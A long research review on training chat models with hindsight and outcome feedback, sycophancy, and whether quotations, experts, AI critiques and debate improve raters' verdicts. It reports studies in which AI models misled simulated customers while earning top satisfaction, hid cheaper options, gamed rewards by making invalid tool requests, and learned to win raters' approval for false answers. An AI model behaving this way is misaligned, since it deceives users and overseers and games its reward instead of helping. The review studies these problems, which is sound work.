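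The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and each learned from 10,000 such comparisons. The researchers trained each one using both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a reward model's scores.

They scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought something without the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one scenario, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other scored 0.77. The table shows the shop results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

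| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

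The instructions for the satisfaction scale already reserved the top mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information" and the bottom mark for misleading or incorrect information. The simulated customers still mostly gave top marks to the chatbot that had misled them. They had no way of knowing they had been misled, so rewording the form wouldn't have fixed this.

Partial hindsight gives raters feedback only about the option they chose, so it can discourage false claims about that option but does much less to discourage leaving out a better one. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher met the requirement and the customer never heard of the cheaper one, so they had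 no reason to complain.

### How 200 people rated the finished chatbots

A language model had done all the rating and buying so far, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through the platform Prolific. These people didn't supply any training data. Half used a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used a version trained on partial hindsight. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios, could ask about the required feature and the price, and then decided whether to buy.

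Participants rated the service right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is how often they returned it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
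| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why a company that collects only immediate ratings could miss the problem. People rated both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, and then the first chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point. Liang and colleagues found that higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility among users of the second chatbot, but they found no significant relationship among users of the first.

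This is good evidence about the trained models' behaviour, because real people made the choices and the ground truth came from a table of product features. But the sample is smaller than the 200 participants suggest, because the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance and each chatbot was tested on only ten scenarios. The hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across those ten, which makes a fluke less likely.

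They also checked whether the simulated customer's preferences matched people's. Thirty people judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority agreed with the model every time. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty. Because these people chose between shops after the conversations, the check supports the simulated immediate preferences more than the simulated hindsight ones.

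### The effect on sycophancy was small

A false claim about a television pleases the customer without endorsing anything the customer already believed. TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, provides some evidence on sycophancy. One test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, and a lower score is better. Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before the shop training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback.

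The score after hindsight feedback was about 5% lower than after immediate feedback, and less than 3% lower than the original model's. Liang and colleagues report no margin of error for these scores. It is mildly encouraging that training on shopping conversations affected this test at all, and that the two kinds of feedback moved the score in opposite directions. But the model trained on hindsight feedback remained nearly as sycophantic as the original, and the test concerns preferences, not false beliefs.

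The results for made-up facts were somewhat better. On TrustLLM's tests of these, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. On HaluEval's question-answering test, the corresponding figures were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58, so nearly all of hindsight feedback's advantage over immediate feedback came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that immediate feedback caused.

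### Can the simulator be wrong?

Letting people follow bad advice to see what happens is slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome instead. They argue that this works even when the assistant's own model does the simulating and makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user, and so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause them.

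For this to hold, the simulator must not treat the assistant's answer as evidence about the world. If a chatbot says a television has 8K resolution, a simulator that sees the conversation may simulate the user receiving an 8K television. Developers can prevent this by giving the simulator the product details and the user's action, but not the conversation. The earlier conversation also shouldn't influence how the rater judges the outcome, but this is harder to ensure because the rater still remembers it.

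Independence prevents the assistant from exaggerating the outcome, but the simulated outcome can still be wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and a simulator swaps the two in a share e of cases, regardless of the answer. If an answer leads to a good outcome with probability p, the simulator reports a good outcome with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. The difference in average reward between two answers is therefore 1 − 2e times the true difference. Occasional random errors shrink this difference, but errors in more than half of cases reverse its sign, so the worse answer gets the higher average reward.

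The table shows how this would affect the earlier example model, which endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time before training at β = 5. Endorsing the claim leads to a good outcome 50% of the time, and correcting it leads to one 70% of the time.

| Outcomes the simulator gets wrong | Reward gap | Endorsements after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 14% |
| 20% | −0.12 | 19% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% |
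| 90% | +0.16 | 49% |

A simulator is unlikely to get 90% of all outcomes wrong, but it could easily do so on a single question that it models incorrectly. Suppose it wrongly treats antibiotics as a cure for colds. In the simulation, a user who follows answer A takes amoxicillin and recovers in two days, while a user who follows answer B rests and stays ill for ten. The rater sensibly prefers A, and the simulated recovery looks like proof that A is correct. Training then rewards the agreeable but false answer, even though the simulator never saw either answer and so was fully independent in the required sense.

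Today's large models are right about colds, but they may be wrong about less familiar subjects. The risk is greatest when the same model writes the answers and simulates the outcomes, because the simulated outcomes will tend to be wrong on the same questions as the answers.

Liang and colleagues did use the assistant's own model as the simulator. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback, so even a less accurate simulator can help a great deal. But this is a weak test of shared misconceptions, because the facts that mattered were product features the researchers had written down. The earlier version of *RLHS* describes the system as supplying "ground truth information about the outcome". The task required no knowledge of medicine or any other subject on which people and models share mistakes. A stronger test would use questions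 that the simulator is known to get wrong.

### Real people who learn the answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that finding out the truth changes what real people think of an assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always correct for some participants, correct half the time for others and always wrong for the rest.

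The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second never saw it. Both groups rated the assistant from 1 to 7 at the end.

| Average rating | Right in the first four | Wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Would rely on its advice: saw correct answers | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Would rely on its advice: never saw them | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong: saw correct answers | 3.0 | 5.6 |
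| How often it was wrong: never saw them | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Students who saw the correct answers rated the reliable assistant 1.6 points higher for reliability than the misleading one. Among students who didn't see the answers, the difference was 0.6 points and not statistically significant, although they did have some sense of which assistant made more mistakes. Those who saw the answers also found the misleading assistant less likeable, so seeing the answers affected approval as well as judgements of reliability.

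The two groups took part at different times, so a third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. In the last conversation, the assistant always argued against an answer the student had given confidently and correctly. When students had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, a previously reliable assistant changed their minds 67% of the time and a previously unreliable one 21% of the time. When they hadn't, the reliable assistant changed their minds 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, which is not a significant difference.

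Jones and colleagues measured people's ratings and reliance but trained no models on this data. Their participants also rated an assistant after five conversations rather than comparing two answers to one question. Still, the results support the main premise of hindsight feedback, because people who can't tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one during a conversation can often do so once they learn the answers. However, the participants learned the answers immediately and without ambiguity, which are close to ideal conditions for feedback.

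### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary and career advice may take a long time to prove right or wrong, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical, political and personal questions never get a clear answer. If people could report outcomes, there would be plenty to collect. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

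Waiting for the outcome is hard because researchers have to keep in touch with people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and invited them back about a year later, but only 439 (37.1%) returned. If 80% of those who returned said that some advice had worked out well, the figure for all 1,182 could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on what happened to the rest. People who lost money on bad advice may be especially keen to return and complain, or they may have deleted the app.

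Shorter studies are easier to run. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks. Those who used an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems and reported in surveys what they had done as a result. The study measured effects on people, but the same design could also collect hindsight ratings of the advice, which developers could use for training.

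If an outcome takes a year to be known, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice by then. Ratings of the old model's answers can still train a reward model, but the new model may no longer give answers like those.

A late rating can also measure the wrong thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from Meta on improving chat characters, found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when exchanges such as "thank you" and "have a good night" were common. Reward models trained on these signals tended to favour flattery, so the developers used their scores only to help choose among candidate answers, not as a direct reward. A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation may know no more about whether the advice was right than they did after the first answer.

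Developers can also mistake continued use for benefit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trained its recommendations on what users did later in a session. One such change improved the overall figures, but longer measurement showed less engagement and retention among some groups of less regular users. Even the longer measurement shows only whether people came back, not whether they benefited.

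The difference between feeling better and being better off can take weeks to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AIs that sought a relationship with the user to AIs that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AIs lifted people's mood about 2.5 points more during conversations, but this benefit faded and their long-term wellbeing didn't improve. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update, and has since said it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

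### Luck, and users who never find out

Good advice sometimes turns out badly. Suppose good advice succeeds 60% of the time and bad advice 50%. If one user follows the good advice and another follows the bad, only the good advice succeeds in 30% of cases, and only the bad advice succeeds in 20%. So when the outcomes differ, the bad advice does better two times in five. This luck averages out over many users, but developers need a lot of data for that, and a single outcome is poor evidence for a single rater.

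The cold is a harder case because almost everyone recovers. A user who follows answer A takes amoxicillin, feels better within a week or so, and may well give the chatbot five stars. A user who follows answer B recovers just as fast but may still wonder whether antibiotics would have helped. Neither user could tell from the recovery which answer was right, and asking them later could turn a vague belief in antibiotics into a confident one.

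Side effects do differ, but individual users would find them hard to interpret. If 5% of people who follow answer B report stomach trouble or something similar, about 13% of those who take antibiotics would too, based on the 2.6-fold risk in the placebo-controlled trials described earlier. Most users of either answer would notice no side effects. A developer could find the difference by comparing the two groups, but would need about 200 users in each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

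Advice about personal conflicts has the same problem. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were less willing to apologise after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Someone who never apologises doesn't learn how the other person would have responded, and if the friendship ends, may take that as confirmation that the chatbot was right.

### Learning from what users do next

Some developers already train on what happens after an answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the programming-tool company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses, such as whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied message. Feedback usually arrives within an hour, and the company can release an updated model about every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that persisted rose by 2.28%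 and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

This is a real outcome at a commercial scale, and it is probably more informative than a thumbs-up because code that doesn't work tends to get removed. But faulty code can survive if nobody notices the fault.

Cursor's experience also shows what can happen when training ignores missing outcomes. Cursor originally discarded cases in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a command to read a file. Since discarded cases couldn't lower the reward, the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward. By analogy, a chatbot trained only on users who report back might learn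 to give advice whose failures go unreported.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message in the conversation. They show the model its earlier prompt together with the user's follow-up, and compare how probable each word of its original answer is with and without the follow-up. For a word yᵢ, the training signal is

log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

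where x is the conversation so far and o is the user's follow-up. A word that becomes less likely once the model has seen the follow-up gets a negative signal. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, training discourages the extra words. The method needs no raters and no reward model. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3 8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a test of knowledge rose from 62.5% to 63.3%.

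Follow-up messages work well for errors that users can see, such as code that crashes or a format that the model ignored. They would work badly for the cold question, because the user who wanted amoxicillin thanks the chatbot for answer A and objects to answer B. If the model gives in to the objection, this method will train it to give the answer the user wants from the start. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation. When that user is mistaken, this reward is close to approval. Their benchmark results don't show whether the method makes models more sycophantic.

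### Events that settle the question

Forecasting avoids most of these problems, because what the forecaster wrote doesn't affect whether the event happens. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and rewarded it based on how each question resolved. The model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, and its stated probabilities became much better calibrated.

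Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let their model search for its own evidence. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and blocked any information published after each question's cutoff date. The reward was a formula for scoring probabilities, which a later section explains. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The model also outperformed all four frontier models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5.

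Both experiments measured the trained model's behaviour and show that training on real outcomes can make a model more accurate without anyone judging its answers. Neither used human preference data or tested how the model treats a user who is wrong. Luck also remains a problem. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) describe rewards from live events as sparse and delayed, and warn that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

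Developers could collect preference data without waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened. They could have a model answer an old question without access to later information, then show raters what happened next. This would suit questions where the model's answer has no effect on the outcome, such as whether a product would be recalled or a law would pass.

Advice is different because it changes what people do. If a user followed answer A, we can see what happened, but not what would have happened after answer B. A simulator can estimate both outcomes if it models the world accurately. A developer could also assign the answers to real users at random and compare the groups, as in a medical trial, but this would mean knowingly giving some people false health advice. Researchers have already run medical trials for colds, so showing raters the results would be quicker and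 safer than waiting to see what happens to each user.

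## Do evidence, expertise and AI assistance make raters' verdicts more accurate?

Showing raters good evidence makes their verdicts more accurate, by 6 points in one large experiment and 14 in a smaller one. Correct explanations and verdicts from an AI also help raters, but incorrect ones mislead them. It is still mostly an assumption that more accurate ratings lead to more accurate chat models, because researchers have rarely compared a model trained on the better ratings with one trained on ordinary ratings.

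To get an informed rating of answer A, which recommends amoxicillin for a cold, the developer could give the rater ten minutes and a search engine, or a quotation from the CDC's fact sheet. It could also hire a doctor as the rater, show the rater an AI's critique, or have two AIs argue for and against the answer.

### Answers that quote their own sources

In early systems, the model supplied the evidence for its own answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had GPT-3 search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. They could see the quotations, so they didn't have to do their own research. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA,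 75% of its answers were true, a higher share than for GPT-3 without the web.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues asked raters for more specific verdicts on GopherCite, a DeepMind system that gives an exact quotation with each answer. Raters decided whether the answer was a plausible reply, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On ordinary factual questions, 80% of the best version's answers passed both tests. On TruthfulQA, 59.3% passed both, but only 22.4% were true. Both figures cover the same answers, so raters accepted at least 36.9% of them as plausible and supported even though they were false. DeepMind later used the approach for Sparrow, a chatbot whose raters saw passages from web searches.

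GopherCite's quotations were real, but some came from satire, fiction or figurative writing. Raters' comments suggest they could see the claims weren't literally true, so with better instructions they would probably have caught some of these cases. Other misleading quotations are harder to spot. Suppose answer A quotes a clinic's page, which correctly says that doctors often prescribe amoxicillin for respiratory infections. The page is about bacterial infections, but a rater who sees only the quotation could sincerely confirm that the answer is right.

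### A separate AI fact-checker

A developer can have another system look for evidence instead of relying on what the answering model chose. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's chatbot to real users. Three specially trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as ground truth.

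The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human-written examples of fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the fact-checker's confidence, which matched its accuracy fairly well.

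The researchers had screened the human raters, who were members of the public, for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters could search the web themselves, and in the first round they rated about 25 sentences an hour. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among the raters of each sentence 80.6%, and the AI alone 87.7%.

The AI was wrong more often when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the human majority's verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This raised accuracy by 10.8 points on those sentences, which were about 15% of the total, and by 1.6 points overall, to 89.3%. They chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences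 might be a little smaller.

### Quotations help, but verdicts can mislead

Jain and colleagues then tested what kind of help raters needed on the hard sentences by comparing ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, or two versions of it with arguments for opposite verdicts.

Individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 hard sentences. Seeing the AI's search results made almost no difference (68.7%), but adding the quotations it had selected raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right on 69.8%, so the extra information seems to have reduced the benefit of the quotations.

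*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern in an earlier experiment. Its 80 participants each judged 20 claims written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims and got 59% right. A second group also read ten passages from Wikipedia and got 73% right, taking 2.5 minutes per claim. A third read an explanation and verdict that ChatGPT had written from the same passages, and got 74% right in 1.0 minute per claim. Two further groups saw either the passages together with the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for both sides.

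ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Separating those claims from the rest shows what the similar averages hide:

| Study | What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, hard sentences | No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| | The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
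| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Passages | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| | Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

(The 45% follows from the other published figures, since the AI was right on 60.5% of the hard sentences and these raters averaged 69.8%.)

In both experiments, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on them, doing best when the AI was right and worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Participants in the second experiment often said that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more care.

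Showing raters the AI's quotations without its verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI can find a useful page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the page can still draw the right one.

The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the share of cases where it is right, g is the number of points raters gain in those cases and h is the number they lose in the others, then

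change in accuracy = a · g − (1 − a) · h

For DeepMind's reasoning and verdicts, g is about 15 and h is about 16, so showing them to raters improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Showing them beats showing quotations alone only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The same calculation for the ChatGPT experiment gives 70%. Routing sends people the cases that are hardest for the AI, so a, the AI's accuracy, is low on those cases. AI verdicts that would help across all sentences can therefore be a poor choice for the sentences people rate.

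The quality of preference data also depends on which cases raters get wrong, not just how many. Two kinds of help could produce the same average accuracy, but errors that come from an AI's verdict are concentrated in cases where that AI is wrong. As with simulated outcomes, this matters most when the chat model being trained shares that AI's misconceptions.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

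Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with quotations so they could take a majority vote. On the hard sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5% of the time. Using these verdicts for the low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

However, the 89.3% came from the first round of raters, and the researchers had opened the new round to people from all the earlier ones. Practice might explain part of the two-point gain, as the researchers acknowledge, and a third wave of experiments suggests that it explains much of the gain. By then, unassisted individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so the quotations added almost nothing. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence,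 now lowered raters' individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Practice seems to have helped raters about as much as the assistance did, which is good news for anyone with experienced raters. Quotations could still be worthwhile for new raters, who may make up much of the workforce on a crowdsourcing site. But every form of assistance slowed raters down, so a developer would have to weigh quotations against letting raters practise.

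Paying raters for accuracy helped less. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their verdicts right, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Unassisted raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them as much as they did without the bonus.

### Other tasks leave less room for people

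Rishub Jain, co-lead author of the DeepMind study, later led an attempt to repeat the result on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on factual knowledge, long documents, advanced science and the detection of deception. On the questions they used to test routing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from human raters was right 49.9% of the time. Routing questions to the humans when the AI was unsure raised accuracy to just 69.3%, a gain too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

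Part of the problem was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Perfect routing would have sent all of those questions to people and reached about 78% accuracy, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions they were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether its answers were right.

For the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI's first answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Raters tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

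Another method had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the hardest parts to people. This improved results by 25 points on questions about long stories but didn't help on the deception tasks. In one deception task, the AI had been talking to someone about gardening, and the smaller questions were about gardening rather than whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

### How much does expertise add?

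None of these experiments had subject experts and lay raters judge the same answers, so they can't show how much more accurate an expert's verdicts would be. The DeepMind study comes closest, because its ground truth came from specially trained fact-checkers. Ordinary raters agreed with them 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% after practice. But these figures only measure agreement with the fact-checkers, so they would not reveal the fact-checkers' own mistakes.

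Experts would probably help most on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Xu and colleagues included. A majority of lay raters chose the right answer there 44.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues note that the results could look very different with experts.

But a professional background doesn't guarantee the right expertise. A doctor is well placed to judge the cold question but might be no better than anyone else at judging an answer about tax. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience to review code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece and could run the code or consult manuals. They still missed many serious bugs, partly because they didn't know the software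 libraries the code used.

### Critiques from an AI

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that quotes parts of an answer and explains what is wrong with them, to help such reviewers. For the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They could easily tell whether a critique had found the bugs because they had inserted them.

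CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique and could edit it covered more of the real problems than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments, which suggests that they weren't accepting whatever it wrote.

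The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

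This is a promising way to find errors that ordinary rating misses, but the fourfold difference overstates how much a critique improves a given verdict. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, which were more likely to contain errors. Some contractors may also have relied too much on the critiques, lowering a rating because they believed a false criticism. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show how often this happened.

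### Two opposed arguments

A single critique can mislead a rater who has no way to check it. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and each can point out the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong. A rater reading one persuasive reply from a chatbot is in roughly the same position as someone hearing only that adviser.

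In the first successful debate experiments, judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. The table gives the results of these experiments and of two later ones that recorded what judges thought before and after the debate.

| Experiment | Judges' accuracy with a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters | 74% | 84% |
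| The same, AI debaters | 80% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), claims about COVID-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The AI debaters of 2023 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and often repeated the same quotations. They were also worse at arguing for wrong answers, which made the single AI adviser less likely to mislead judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used stronger debaters and reports that human judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

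The two later experiments are more relevant to agreeable falsehoods because they accounted for what people already believed. In the COVID-19 experiment, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate. A single adviser lowered the accuracy of similar judges from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose by about 16 points. This suggests that people can give up a misconception when a debater argues against it.

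The judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options. The group that saw debates also started well below the group with a single adviser, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean. The groups finished about 9 points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance with roughly 80 to 90 people in each.

Debate can also make a majority vote more useful. If three judges are each right 41.3% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right only 37% of the time. If each is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right 61% of the time. Similarly, when Carro and colleagues pooled their judges' verdicts, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

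A debate also takes longer to read than a verdict, and it can leave people unsure. Raters in the DeepMind study who saw arguments for both sides did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters without help. They had a lot to read, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. In the ChatGPT experiment, showing both sides instead of a single explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right.

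Many developers now use AI judges instead of people, and the evidence that debate improves accuracy is weaker for AI judges. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without giving them false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant.

### Do better verdicts produce better models?

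Jain, Si, Xu, Carro and their colleagues measured raters' verdicts but did not train a chat model on them. McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle whether critiques lead to better models, which is to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the two. They found this too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They also explain that this assumption could fail because a critic that removes some human biases may introduce new ones, and the trained model could learn to exploit any that are consistent.

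McAleese and colleagues' work on CriticGPT offers some indirect support. Contractors who had inserted a bug themselves knew very well what a critique should say. Critic models trained only on rankings of unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to refer to. The comparison isn't clean because the code was different too, and the model learned to write critiques instead of answers to users.

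WebGPT and GopherCite learned from ratings by people who could see sources. But both systems could also use web pages when answering, and neither team trained a matching version on ratings made without sources. WebGPT's better score on TruthfulQA could therefore come from web access rather than better-informed raters.

In theory, a small improvement in ratings could have a large effect on the trained model. In the earlier example, raters chose an answer endorsing a false claim 55% of the time, and training at β = 5 raised the model's endorsements from 30% to 54%. Suppose quotations lowered that 55% to 49%, matching their 6-point improvement to verdicts on DeepMind's hard sentences. The same training would then lower endorsements from 30% to 26%. This calculation assumes that better verdicts on single sentences carry over to choices between whole answers, which none of these studies tested.

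It also assumes that the evidence stays as good during training as it was in the experiment. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method encourages a model to pick sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming and wishing lead to success, it cited an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

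Choosing among many answers makes the problem worse. Suppose one draft in 100 supports a false claim with a convincing quotation. A system that writes 64 drafts has a 47% chance of producing at least one such draft. If raters accepted such quotations in the training data, the reward model may well give that draft the highest score. This could happen without any intention to deceive, just as Wen and colleagues' models became better at getting raters to accept wrong answers though no one trained them to.

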